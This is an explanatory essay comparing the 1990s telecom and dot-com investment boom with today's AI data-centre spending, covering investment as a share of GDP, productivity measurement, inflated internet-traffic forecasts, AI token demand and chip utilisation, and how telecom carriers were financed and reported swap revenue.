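# The 1990s telecom and dot-com boom as a precedent for AI investment and its measured productivity

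## The two investment booms and how productivity is measured

The telecom and dot-com boom was a surge in US business spending on communications networks, computers and internet companies from about 1995 to 2000. It ended in 2001 and 2002, when share prices and investment collapsed. Telecom companies had laid fibre-optic cable well before there was enough data traffic to fill it, and many of those who had financed them lost most of their money. During the boom, US output per hour of work began to grow about twice as fast as before. This was surprising because businesses had bought computers for decades with little visible effect on national productivity figures.

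Economists and investors now use those years as a precedent for spending on artificial intelligence. A few technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips that run AI systems, while the effect on national productivity is still small. The precedent is easy to misuse because the overbuilding of fibre and the productivity gains from computers were largely separate. Telecom companies built too much fibre, while the gains came from many kinds of businesses and continued after the telecom companies had failed.

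### From Solow's remark to the telecom bust

In July 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in a review of a book on American manufacturing for *The New York Times Book Review*, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists call this the Solow paradox, and productivity growth stayed slow for another eight years. *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004) puts average growth in US output per hour at 1.4% a year from 1973 to 1995. From 1995 to the end of 2003 the average was 3.1%. In most explanations, information technology accounts for much of the faster growth, but not all of it.

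The telecom boom started a little later. In February 1996 Congress passed the Telecommunications Act, which opened local telephone service to more competition while fibre optics, digital wireless networks and dial-up internet access were improving quickly. According to Doms, business investment in communications equipment grew by almost 20% a year, adjusted for prices, between 1995 and 2000. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom itself from 1997 and the bust from 2000. In their account, changes in technology and regulation set off the boom and made the industry's future very hard to predict, and the market forecasts of the time were badly wrong.

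Technology shares peaked in March 2000, but at the end of that year companies were still spending 29% more on communications equipment than twelve months earlier, by Doms's figures. Information technology (IT) investment, meaning business spending on computers, communications equipment and software, then fell by almost 17% in 2001. Doms estimates that telecom companies made more than two-thirds of that cut. Global Crossing and WorldCom, two of the big network owners, went bankrupt in 2002, and telecom bondholders got back little more than 20% of their money. Output per hour, meanwhile, grew by more than 4% a year from the end of 2000 to the end of 2003, faster than during the boom.

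### How large each boom was

Neither boom has a single agreed size. The clearest starting measure is capital spending, the amount companies tell shareholders they spent on buildings, equipment and other lasting assets. Dividing it by the same year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the country produces, makes the two periods comparable.

According to Doms, capital spending by publicly traded telecom companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then fell to $49 billion in 2002. The 2000 peak was about 1.2% of US GDP, which was a little over $10 trillion that year. Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, also puts the peak of telecom and fibre spending at 1.2% of GDP.

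For AI, the matching companies are the hyperscalers, which operate the largest cloud data centres. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier, and their forecasts for the whole year add up to $720–740 billion (Fitzgerald 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). That is nearly three times the level of two years earlier (Chang 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). It is about 2.3% of GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. The total is higher when more companies are counted. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, includes Oracle and projects more than $800 billion for 2026. Klein (2026), in *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom*, also includes SpaceX and puts the six companies' spending in the third quarter at an annual rate of $1 trillion, or about 3% of GDP.

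On the same definition, AI spending is running at about twice the telecom peak. That ratio is probably somewhat too high, partly because the hyperscalers spend a larger share abroad than the telecom companies did. Doms found that US government figures for telecom investment were about 90% of the company totals. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, uses 70% as a rough US share for data centre networking, in line with where hyperscalers spend. Applying those percentages gives about 1.1% of GDP for telecom in 2000 and 1.6% for the four companies in 2026. Some of the hyperscalers' spending also has nothing to do with AI. Of the $78.7 billion Amazon spent in the third quarter, $51.1 billion went to its cloud division.

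If fibre alone stands for the 1990s, the gap widens, but nobody can say by how much. The national accounts divide telecom investment into communications equipment and communications structures, with no line for fibre, so we know only that fibre was some part of the 1.2%. The figures that commentators quote for "telecom and fibre" cover the whole industry. Van Nieuwerburgh's March 2026 draft gives one such figure, an average of 0.8% of GDP for 1996–2003, and the September version compares a projected AI average of 3.6% for 2025–2032 with the earlier infrastructure booms. On those figures, the AI build-out would exceed even the railroads, which averaged about 2.4% in 1865–1890. But the telecom and AI averages aren't directly comparable, because the first includes the bust years and the second is a forecast with no bust in it. The forecast also rose from 2.8% to 3.6% in the six months between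 the two drafts.

The comparison reverses when all IT investment is counted. Businesses outside telecom were also buying computers and software in the 1990s, as a column carried by Advisor Perspectives (2025) pointed out in objecting to comparisons with telecom alone. Doms puts total IT investment in 2000 at $401.6 billion, around 4% of GDP. That figure includes every firm's office computers, so it isn't comparable with the hyperscalers' 2.3%. Today's figure needs to be equally broad, and Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) provide one in *Financing the AI boom*. They find that all IT-related investment reached 5% of GDP by mid-2025, just above its peak in 2000. Much of that 5% predates AI, however. The part they tie to AI, investment in data centres and chip factories, was about 1% of GDP, half the rise in IT investment during the 1990s.

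| What is counted, as a share of US GDP | 1990s | AI | AI relative to the 1990s | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibre alone, against hyperscaler spending | Some part of 1.2% | About 2.3% (2026) | More than double | Doms; Fitzgerald |
| Capital spending of the leading companies | 1.2% (2000) | About 2.3% (2026) | About double | Doms; Fitzgerald |
| Eight-year average of the build-out | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 3.6% (2025–2032, projected) | More than four times | Van Nieuwerburgh |
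| All IT investment | Just under 5% (2000) | 5% (mid-2025) | Slightly larger | Aldasoro and colleagues |
| Increase during the boom | About 2 points (all IT, 1994–2000) | About 1 point (AI-related, to mid-2025) | About half | Aldasoro and colleagues |

The figures for mid-2025 are already out of date. In January 2026, Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) judged the rise in AI investment not particularly large by historical standards. By July, another BIS paper, *The AI investment race* (2026), ranked the build-out among the largest technology-driven investment booms in US history. In the most recent official numbers, reported by Klein, business spending on computers, telecom equipment and data centre shells was 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, compared with a steady 1.3% from 2009 to 2024. This increase of 1.2 percentage points is still smaller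 than the rise of about 2 points in all IT investment in the 1990s, but most of it has come since the end of 2024, whereas the earlier rise took six years.

Investment's share of GDP measures its scale, not its contribution to growth. US companies import most of the AI equipment they install, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy and found that the AI build-out had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

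### Spending, prices and output per hour

All the percentages above are nominal: they use the money that companies actually spent. Real figures remove price changes, and for computers the difference is enormous. Doms has a simple example. Suppose businesses spend 10% less on computers than the year before, while computer prices fall 20%. Spending is now 0.90 of what it was and prices are 0.80 of what they were, so the quantity of computing bought is

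0.90 ÷ 0.80 = 1.125

times the old quantity. Real investment has risen by 12.5% in a year when nominal investment fell. The actual figures for the late 1990s were more extreme. Between 1995 and 2000 spending on computers rose 7.1% a year, computer prices fell 21% a year, and real investment therefore grew by almost 36% a year. The bust also looks milder in real terms. Businesses spent about as much on IT in 2002 as in 1999, and got 30% more for it.

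Real figures are good for following one kind of equipment over a few years, but they can mislead badly over decades. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Seeing Double*, puts US investment in communications equipment in early 1996 at $12.9 billion a year, in 2017 dollars. Businesses paid far more than that at the time. Telecom companies alone had capital spending of $47 billion in 1995, and communications equipment was among their largest purchases. The real figure is so low mainly because it values 1996 purchases at 2017 prices, and equipment of equal capability had become much cheaper by then. O'Trakoun then places the telecom series beside one for all information processing equipment and software in the 2020s, a far wider category, which begins at $1.2 trillion. Taken at face value, the two series would suggest that the AI boom started out about a hundred times as large as the telecom boom. Nominal shares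 of GDP avoid this problem.

Productivity statistics are built on real figures. Labour productivity is output, adjusted for inflation, per hour worked. It can rise for several reasons, and economists separate them with a method called growth accounting:

growth in output per hour = capital deepening + improvement in worker skills + growth in total factor productivity

Capital deepening is an increase in the amount of capital, such as machines, buildings and software, per hour worked. Its contribution to growth in output per hour is the growth of capital per hour multiplied by capital's share of national income. Total factor productivity (TFP) growth is what remains after subtracting the contributions of capital and labour. Suppose, hypothetically, that output per hour grows 3%, capital per hour grows 4.5%, and capital's share of income is one third. Capital deepening then contributes 1.5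 percentage points. If better skills contribute another 0.3 points, TFP growth is the remaining 1.2. Nobody observes TFP directly, and Doms repeats an old description of it as a measure of economists' ignorance. It includes gains from better methods and reorganised firms, but also every error in the other terms.

The split between capital deepening and TFP matters for judging an investment boom. A firm that buys more computers can raise its output per hour through capital deepening alone, without any change in how people work. Wasted investment lowers TFP, because a cable that nobody uses adds to measured capital but not to output. Doms uses this as a rough test of whether US business as a whole had squandered its IT budgets. If it had, TFP should have suffered, but TFP growth picked up both during and after the spending surge. Doms admits that the test is not conclusive, because many other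 things affect TFP. It also can't rule out waste by the telecom companies, because an industry investing around 1% of GDP a year can waste a good deal of money without noticeably changing the national figure.

### Three delays in one word

The "lag" before a new technology's benefits appear can refer to any of three delays. Companies can build something long before anyone uses it. They can use it for years before they get more output per hour from it. And output per hour can rise before the statistics show it clearly. The fibre of the late 1990s was in the first delay. Solow's computers were past it by 1987, since they were already on people's desks. O'Trakoun notes that demand eventually caught up with the telecom networks. Even if it also catches up with every data centre, we can't infer from this how long a bank or a hospital will need to reorganise its work around AI.

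The wait between building and use currently looks short for AI chips, which Klein describes as in tight supply, but it is longer for data centres. Meta has a stake in two data centre projects, in Texas and Louisiana, but according to Fitzgerald it will not start leasing them until 2028 and 2029. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

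Whether use of a technology leads to higher productivity depends on the customers. Doms cites studies by the consultancy McKinsey, which found that buying IT did little by itself and that organisations also had to change how they did business. Doms also cites Susanto Basu and colleagues, who argue that the TFP gains of the early 2000s came from investments made several years before. AI is at an early stage of this process. In Census surveys cited by O'Trakoun, 3.7% of US businesses used AI in September 2023 and nearly 10% did two years later. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption has grown fast since then, but that most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had a small effect on national productivity growth so far, and think that growth may increase over the next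 several years as workers and firms learn to use the technology better.

Even real productivity gains take time to recognize. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) first estimated that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026. In November, with fuller data, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put it at 4.3%. A revision that large can also change estimates of output per hour. Errors in measuring prices take longer to correct. Doms thought it very likely that prices of software and communications equipment had fallen faster than the official indexes showed, which would mean that real investment in the 1990s was higher than recorded at the time. A single good year is also weak evidence of a lasting acceleration, because productivity growth varies with the business cycle. Economists can date the 1990s acceleration to 1995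 only because they have data for later years.

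## Forecasts of demand for internet traffic and for AI computing

Companies that build networks or data centres have to estimate demand years ahead. In the late 1990s, telecom executives, officials and journalists repeatedly claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Traffic had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996. From 1997 it doubled roughly once a year, but investors and many carriers kept planning for the faster rate.

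### How one company's figure became a fact about the internet

*Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001) estimates that traffic on US backbones, the long-distance lines that link smaller networks, rose from about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994 to 1,500 at the end of 1996 (a terabyte is a trillion bytes). This hundredfold rise, equivalent to doubling every 110 days, came with the first popular web browsers and with services such as AOL connecting their customers to the internet. Coffman and Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T, found that traffic grew about 100% a year from 1997 through 2000. Their evidence was incomplete, so they used "doubling each year" to mean growth of anywhere between 70% and 150%.

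The figure of 100 days came from UUNet, the WorldCom subsidiary that ran the largest backbone. In *Re: off-topic: historical query concerning the Internet bubble*, Odlyzko (2010) reviewed statements made between 1997 and 2001 by UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, and its executive John Sidgmore. For most of that time they meant the capacity of UUNet's own network, the most that its lines could carry, rather than traffic. Sidgmore told a conference in May 1998 that the rest of the industry was growing more slowly. In the questions afterwards, the engineer Bob Lucky asked about traffic and Sidgmore answered about capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the difference.

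The mistake had already appeared in print in April 1998, in *The Emerging Digital Economy*, a US Department of Commerce report by Margherio, Henry and colleagues. *The Emerging Digital Economy* listed as a fact that all internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, and named UUNet as the source six pages later. It cited a white paper from the software company Inktomi, which credited O'Dell, as Odlyzko noted in an earlier message in the same thread. Margherio and colleagues warned that reliable statistics on the internet economy were hard to find. The Associated Press opened its story with the 100-day figure and attributed it to the government.

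People were still claiming that internet traffic doubled every three or four months years after its growth had slowed. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* quotes Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who wrote that data traffic was doubling every 90 days in 1999. In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months and that US fibre would therefore be unable to meet demand in the next few years. In March 2000 the chairman of the London Internet Exchange said its traffic doubled about every hundred days. The exchange's website implied about 230 days, according to Odlyzko's slides, *Internet growth myths*.

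The figure is doubtful even as a claim about UUNet's capacity. In a lecture in May 2000, O'Dell said capacity was growing tenfold a year, but his slides showed sevenfold growth a year, from 5,281 miles of 622-megabit line in mid-1997 to 268,794 in mid-1999. In March 2001, UUNet claimed on its website to have enough of that line to circle the earth ten times, or about 250,000 miles, which is slightly less than O'Dell's figure for mid-1999.

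### Why so few people checked

Until the end of 1994, the US National Science Foundation paid for the main internet backbone and measured its traffic carefully. That network closed in 1995, and most of the commercial carriers that replaced it did not release their figures. According to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, true growth took five years to become visible, and then only through sales of hardware and bandwidth. Odlyzko thought the Department of Justice probably had the best statistics, from its review of the proposed Sprint-WorldCom merger, but the department never published them.

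Missing data can't be the whole explanation, because a better estimate was available by October 1998, six months after the Commerce Department's report. *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) put growth at about 100% a year and noted that this was lower than the rates people often cited.

Many insiders also knew that the traffic growth figure was false. In 2010 Odlyzko asked network engineers what they had believed at the time, and *RE: off-topic: summary on Internet traffic growth History* (Lee, 2010) reproduces his summary of their answers. Newcomers at small providers had tended to believe the figure because their own traffic had sometimes exploded (one business grew a thousandfold in two years). Veterans at large carriers were sure by the late 1990s that it was false, but did not say so publicly. Some did not want to embarrass colleagues. Others found the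 figure useful because expansion plans get little scrutiny when demand is exploding. Managers at the carrier Genuity feared that reporting an accurate number would make it look as if the company was losing market share.

These recollections date from a decade later, but Odlyzko saw one case himself. AT&T's internet division was telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year, until he met its managers at the end of 2000 and persuaded them that it was only doubling. AT&T's own traffic was growing about fourfold a year, so its market share was doubling. Many at the meeting still seemed disappointed. They had believed in the boom, and the story that AT&T was falling behind had helped them get money from the rest of the company.

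### The arithmetic of doubling every three months

Odlyzko's test of the claim requires no inside information. It starts from the last reliable public figure, about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Six years contain 24 periods of three months, so doubling every three months would have produced

15 × 2²⁴ ≈ 250 million terabytes a month

by the end of 2000. The United States had at most 150 million internet users. Each of them would have had to account for about 5 megabits per second, day and night. Most used modems that managed 28 kilobits per second at best, and were online for less than an hour a day. Doubling every 100 days gives about 59 million terabytes, which is no more believable.

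| End of year | Terabytes a month if traffic had doubled every three months | Coffman and Odlyzko's figures |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 15 | 16 (measured) |
| 1995 | 240 | Unknown |
| 1996 | 3,800 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 61,000 | 2,500–4,000 |
| 1998 | 980,000 | 5,000–8,000 |
| 1999 | 16 million | 10,000–16,000 |
| 2000 | 250 million | 20,000–35,000 |

By the end of 2000, the claim was wrong by a factor of at least 7,000. The figures after 1994 in the right-hand column are estimates from limited evidence, and other experts disagreed with them. According to Caslon, an online guide to networks, Lawrence Roberts, one of the designers of the internet's forerunner, estimated that traffic was growing fourfold a year by early 2001, while Vint Cerf, another internet pioneer, thought 80–100% a year more likely. Even at Roberts's rate, traffic would have doubled only every six months, far less often than every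 100 days.

Forecasters made a further mistake when they applied the internet's supposed growth to the whole telephone and data network. At the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of US long-distance bandwidth, as Odlyzko shows in *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*. Private data lines, which companies rented for their own use, took 45% and were growing 40% a year. Voice calls took the other 45% and were growing 10% a year. Over four years those rates give

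0.10 × 2⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.45 × 1.1⁴ ≈ 4

times the original demand. This matches Odlyzko's figure for actual growth in demand from the end of 1997 to the end of 2001.

### How one strand came to carry forty times as much

Even with a correct traffic forecast, planners would have laid too much cable if they had underestimated how much data a strand of fibre could carry. An optical fibre carries data as pulses of laser light. Early systems sent one wavelength, or colour, of light down each strand. With wavelength multiplexing, equipment at one end combines many wavelengths, each carrying its own stream of data, and equipment at the other end separates them. A carrier can therefore multiply the capacity of an existing cable without digging, by replacing equipment along the route.

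Between 1996 and 2000, multiplexing raised the capacity of a strand of fibre from about 2.5 to 100 gigabits per second, or fortyfold. Internet traffic that doubled every year grew sixteenfold in those four years, so carriers could have carried it on 0.4 times as many strands as before (16 ÷ 40). Doubling every 100 days would have meant 25,000 times the traffic, which would have required more than 600 times as many strands even with the new equipment. Someone who believed the 100-day figure could therefore have taken multiplexing into account and still concluded that the country was short of fibre.

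Odlyzko estimates that US carriers increased the total length of their long-distance fibre fivefold between the end of 1997 and the end of 2001, and that better multiplexing multiplied each strand's capacity by a hundred. Together these changes raised potential capacity about 500 times, while demand rose fourfold. By 2002 the best systems could send 800 gigabits per second down a single fibre, while all US backbone traffic averaged about 300 gigabits per second. In practice, one fibre could not have carried it all, because traffic has peaks, goes to many places and needs spare routes.

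The industry had earlier underestimated demand. Around 1990, according to Coffman and Odlyzko, carriers and most equipment makers expected traffic to grow about as slowly as voice calls and argued that they would not need multiplexing. Around 1995, they thought eight wavelengths would be enough for the foreseeable future. The boom in traffic left them short of equipment, which probably made the extravagant forecasts that followed easier to believe.

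### What outsiders can see of AI demand

The nearest AI equivalent of terabytes a month is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that language models read and write. As with internet traffic after 1994, the public depends on figures that companies choose to release. The most useful series comes from Google and covers requests that customers' software sends directly to its models through an API. Google's *Q4 earnings call* gives 10 billion tokens a minute for the last quarter of 2025, up from 7 billion in the previous quarter. By October 2026 the figure was nearly 32 billion, up 40% in three months, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026).

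This is a 4.6-fold rise in a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. Internet traffic grew more slowly than this in the late 1990s but faster in 1995–96. Another six years of growth at this rate would bring Google's API to about 290 trillion tokens a minute, or roughly 600 a second for every person on earth. A similar extrapolation was enough to disprove the claim about internet traffic, because no modem could carry that much data. The extrapolation is less decisive for AI, since agents can produce tokens that no person ever reads. The limits are chips, electricity and money. At today's prices Google's customers would have to spend 9,000 times as much, so growth at this rate can last only if tokens become enormously cheaper.

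Forecasters could also repeat the UUNet mistake of taking one fast-growing company for the whole market. OpenRouter is a service that passes customers' requests to many AI models. According to *OpenRouter Now Processes More Than a Quadrillion Tokens a Year* (2026), by its investor Menlo Ventures, its volume grew from about 100 trillion tokens a year in spring 2025 to 1.5 quadrillion in May 2026. That is a doubling every 93 days. But 1.5 quadrillion a year is less than 3 billion a minute, under a tenth of what Google's API alone handled by October.

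Token counts are also a poor guide to how much people get out of AI. Google's total across all its products passed 1.3 quadrillion a month in 2025, but The Decoder, in *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month*, argued that the number mainly measures computing effort and was growing faster than actual use. A model that reasons at length before answering uses many more tokens on the same question. Token counts don't translate simply into income either, because what customers pay depends on whether they send or receive the tokens and on how the provider stores repeated requests (EconoTimes, *Google Says Gemini 4 Neon Processed 100 Trillion API Tokens*, 2026). Telecom had a similar gap between traffic and revenue. In 2000 US mobile phones carried less than a tenth as much data as the internet backbones, by Coffman and Odlyzko's estimate, but earned about twice as much.

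### Shortages and idle chips

Sellers of computing say that demand exceeds what they can supply, and for most of 2026 other evidence supported this. In July, in *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) attributed an 82% rise in Google's cloud revenue to strong demand for AI. According to *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026), Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, again reported surging demand in October. In January, Amazon had raised its price for reserving some Nvidia accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Until then, such prices had only fallen since Amazon's cloud service began in 2006.

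Rented AI chips can sit idle even when there is a shortage of chips to rent. The software company Cast AI looked at 23,000 clusters of business servers and found that the average accelerator was working at 5% of capacity, as TechNewsWorld reports in *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*. Cast AI sells tools for reducing this waste, and its sample is weak evidence about the giant data centres where AI companies train their models. One possible explanation for the finding is that companies that fear a shortage reserve more chips than they need, which makes the shortage worse.

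"Utilisation" can also refer to very different measures. The University of Chicago's *Utilization* page reports that jobs on one of its clusters took up 77.7% of the available accelerator hours, but warns that this counts the hours assigned to users. A chip can be assigned all day and do almost no calculations. Someone could describe the same cluster as sold out, 78% used or nearly idle, depending on whether they counted reservations, assignments or calculations.

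In November 2026, a surplus of unsold servers suddenly appeared and rental rates fell, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. SpaceX cut the rent on Nvidia's Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11, and the AI company Anthropic handed chips back, according to Parekh's *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). In The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, brokers said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they had committed to.

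It is too early to call this a glut. Parekh expects new US limits on Chinese companies' access to chips to free capacity for American companies, at least for a while, so part of the surplus may come from regulation rather than weaker demand. Rents are also hard to interpret because measures of them differ. In mid-October, the price of an hour on an Nvidia H100, an older chip, was $2.74 in one index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). But start-ups are renting out spare servers, which shows that some of the earlier "demand" was for reservations that nobody used.

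### Whether cheaper computing fills the data centres

As with multiplexing, even a correct forecast of AI use will lead to too many data centres if each task comes to need less computing, because the same chips can then serve more customers. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that was close to the best of its time and cost about a tenth as much to run. A tenfold saving across the whole industry would more than cancel a year of growth at the pace of Google's API.

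Outsiders have to infer this kind of efficiency mostly from prices. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) studied what AI companies charge per token and found that better chips explain almost none of the fall in costs. Nearly all of it comes from total factor productivity, which Du interprets as better software and model design. If so, the comparison with fibre is close, because better software raises the output of chips that are already installed, just as multiplexing raised the capacity of buried cable. But Du also finds that competition drove prices down faster after May 2024, and accepting a thinner profit margin lowers a company's prices without reducing the computing it needs.

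Those who expect data centres to fill up despite efficiency gains usually cite the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently makes it cheaper to use, and that people then use more of it in total. Whether they do depends on how strongly they respond to price. Suppose better software lets the same chips produce ten times as many tokens, and the price per token falls to a tenth. If customers then use twenty times as many tokens, the industry needs twice as many chips. If they use only four times as many, six in ten of the existing chips are left idle.

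There are good reasons to expect demand to respond strongly to lower prices. *Photons = Tokens* lists bulk document processing and continuous code generation among the uses that became affordable after DeepSeek's release. It calls the result an explosion of demand, but its figures for the growing share of AI electricity used to run models are for 2023 and 2024, before that release. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that customers can spend the savings on better answers by letting a model reason for longer and check its own work. Each task then uses more tokens, so the computing it needs may not fall at all, even though each token needs less.

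The direct evidence is mixed. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found some signs of Jevons's effect among cheap, fast models, whose total use rose sharply as customers applied them to many more tasks. Across all models, though, use responded only weakly to price, and many customers paid more for quality. The study covers one platform and relies partly on comparing cheap models with expensive ones, so it is a weak guide to what happens when all prices fall together.

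Later OpenRouter figures seem to fit the Jevons paradox better, but they are inconsistent and may overstate the growth in demand for computing. Asplund, in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, estimates that token volume nearly tripled in the months after March 2026 while the company's income per token fell about 60%. Those estimates imply that total income rose by about a fifth, but Asplund also reports that it grew 29% a month for four months, which would nearly triple it. Much of the growth also came from customers choosing cheaper Chinese models. If those models need less computing per token, demand for chips may have grown less than token volume.

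Telecom investors relied on the same argument. "Capacity actually creates demand in this business," wrote the telecom analyst Jack Grubman, in a passage that Odlyzko quotes. But when Britain's academic network, JANET, doubled its link to the United States in May 1998, traffic rose by less than a third, and the share of the link in use on working days fell from nearly 60% to about 35%, according to daily records that Coffman and Odlyzko checked. JANET had announced within days of the upgrade that users were already filling the new capacity. Odlyzko also reports that on the Swiss academic network's link across the Atlantic, traffic grew 88% a year between 1996 and early 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Traffic there showed only a brief spurt when the network tripled its capacity.

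In both cases use grew as capacity did, but much more slowly. Odlyzko thought new technologies still took about a decade to spread widely, despite talk of "internet time". Demand for the telecom networks eventually caught up, so Jevons may prove right about AI as well. But accelerators lose value much faster than buried fibre, and their owners cannot wait ten years for customers to find new uses for them.

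## How the building was financed and who bore the losses

A company that builds ahead of demand has to pay for its network before customers pay to use it. Established telephone companies could use revenue from their existing subscribers. Most carriers that entered the business after 1996 had few subscribers, so they sold shares, issued bonds, and borrowed from banks and equipment makers. When prices fell too fast for traffic growth to make up the difference, many of them could not pay their interest, and the losses spread to their investors, suppliers and workers.

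### New carriers and their creditors

Before 1996, most parts of the United States had only one local telephone company. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 removed legal barriers to competition, required the established local companies to exchange calls with newcomers, and made them rent out parts of their networks. A start-up could rent the line into a customer's office, connect it to its own switch and begin selling service without wiring a whole city. The number of new local carriers rose from 30 to 711 by 2000.

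Renting lines saved these carriers money, but they still needed switches, sales staff and often their own fibre. A carrier typically planned to sell shares first and then issue high-yield bonds, which pay more interest because the issuer is more likely to default. It expected to lose money for several years while it built, then refinance its debts once it had enough customers, so its creditors were relying on customers it did not yet have.

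Rising share prices made this borrowing easier. *Fundamental instability* (Noam, 2006) describes a credit cycle in which lenders base how much they will lend on the value of a company's assets. When markets rise, the company can borrow more, which supports further rises, and the process reverses when markets fall. Noam adds that Wall Street analysts tended to judge a carrier's progress by physical measures such as miles of fibre, so a carrier could impress them by building more network, whether or not anyone used it. Capital spending in the long-distance industry grew 29% a year from 1996 to 2001, more than tripling. Global Crossing ran up $12.4 billion in debt while building a 100,000-mile network, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal.

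### Loans from the equipment makers

Suppliers also lent carriers the money to buy their products. The supplier recorded a sale, and the carrier was supposed to repay the loan from future subscribers' bills. According to Lucent's *Form 10-K* (2001), the annual report it filed with regulators, some customers would not let a supplier bid for a project unless it arranged long-term financing. Lucent, formerly AT&T's equipment business, received such requests, some for a billion dollars or more for a single project. Nortel's *Form 10-K* for 2001 also attributes the Canadian rival's heavy lending in 1999 and 2000 to competition. Nortel's loans sometimes covered installation and day-to-day running costs as well as equipment.

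| Customer financing, $ billion | Lent, 2000 | Promised but not yet lent, 2000 | Lent, 2001 | Promised but not yet lent, 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucent (end of September) | 2.0 | 6.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Nortel (end of December) | 1.5 | 4.1 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

These figures include some bank loans that Lucent guaranteed and show Nortel's loans before deductions for expected losses. The networking company Cisco had another $1.9 billion in loan commitments in July 2001.

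Lucent's and Nortel's loans to customers were too small to have paid for much of the boom. About $3.5 billion was outstanding in late 2000, while US telecom companies spent $121 billion on capital projects that year. The loans' true contribution was larger, because both suppliers sold many of them to banks and other investors. Those buyers withdrew in 2001, and the suppliers had to keep loans they had meant to sell. Lucent's customers also kept borrowing as the market collapsed, so the amount they owed rose by half even though Lucent was cancelling commitments to lend.

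By September 2001 Lucent had set aside $2.1 billion against the $3.0 billion in loans that customers had drawn, so it expected to lose 70% of that money. Nortel expected to lose about two-thirds of its customer loans. Three projects accounted for more than half of the $2.2 billion that Lucent charged against its 2001 results for bad debts and customer loans. They included projects for Winstar, a US carrier that filed for bankruptcy in April 2001, and One.Tel, an Australian carrier that failed the following month. Lucent had nearly finished building One.Tel's mobile network and ended up owning it.

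In a later complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that some Lucent staff had offered customers undisclosed credits and side agreements to win sales in at least ten transactions in fiscal 2000. It also alleged that Lucent had improperly recorded revenue from these deals.

### How two carriers could sell each other the same thing

Carriers also traded capacity through indefeasible rights of use (IRUs), long-term contracts to use another company's fibre or conduit. These contracts usually ran for 20 or 25 years, according to an SEC staff memo on Global Crossing (2002). Swapping IRUs could make good business sense, because a carrier with a cable across the Atlantic and a carrier with one across the Pacific could each offer customers both routes without building a second cable.

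The same deal could also make both carriers appear to be growing. Suppose each sells the other $100 million of capacity for 20 years, so the two payments cancel out. If each carrier records the whole sale at once but spreads the cost of the capacity it bought evenly over the 20 years, its first-year accounts show $100 million of revenue from the deal and $5 million of cost for that capacity. If it spread both, they would show $5 million of each.

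| Each carrier's first year, $ million | Sale recorded at once | Sale spread over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received minus cash paid | 0 | 0 |
| Revenue | 100 | 5 |
| Cost of the capacity bought | 5 | 5 |
| Revenue minus that cost | 95 | 0 |

In the second year, the first method produces no revenue and another $5 million of cost. A carrier that wants to report growth therefore needs a bigger swap every year. Qwest, a long-distance carrier based in Denver, seems to have followed this pattern. According to an SEC statement republished by Mondo Visione, Qwest first sold IRUs to meet its revenue targets, then turned to swaps when demand for IRUs declined. Staff called such sales "one hit wonders" and compared the company's reliance on them to an addiction. The SEC also alleged that an executive knew of secret side agreements with Qwest's IRU customers.

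The carriers defended their swaps at a congressional hearing covered by EE World, arguing that the deals had helped them expand their networks, that auditors had approved the accounting, and that swaps and capacity sales brought in only a small part of revenue. Global Crossing's executives also wrote to Congress that the swaps had nothing to do with the company's difficulties, according to Channel Futures' *Tricks of the Trade*. A critic in the same article replied that Global Crossing either did not need some of the capacity it bought or could not connect it to its network.

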